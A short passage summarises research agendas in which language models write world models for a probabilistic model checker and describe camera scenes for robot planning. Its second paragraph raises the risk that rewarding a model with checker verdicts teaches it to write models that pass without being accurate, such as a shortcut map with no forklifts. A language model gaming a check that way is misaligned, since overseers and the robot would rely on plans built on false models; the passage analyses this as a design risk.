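For unfamiliar places, Delgrange suggests that a language model write a small world model as a program for a probabilistic model checker. The checker looks for violations of the specification, the language model revises the program, and the robot tries the resulting plan and collects new observations. Zheng and colleagues similarly propose that AI models turn camera images into an explicit description of objects and their relations, and that the component producing this description should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. They list the fidelity of such abstractions as an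 open research challenge.

Both are research agendas, so no results yet show how well the combined systems would work. Delgrange also suggests using the checker's verdicts as a reward for training the language model. This could teach it to write models that pass the check whether or not they are accurate. A model of the shortcut with no forklifts would pass easily, so the reward would also have to depend on what the robot finds when it goes there.
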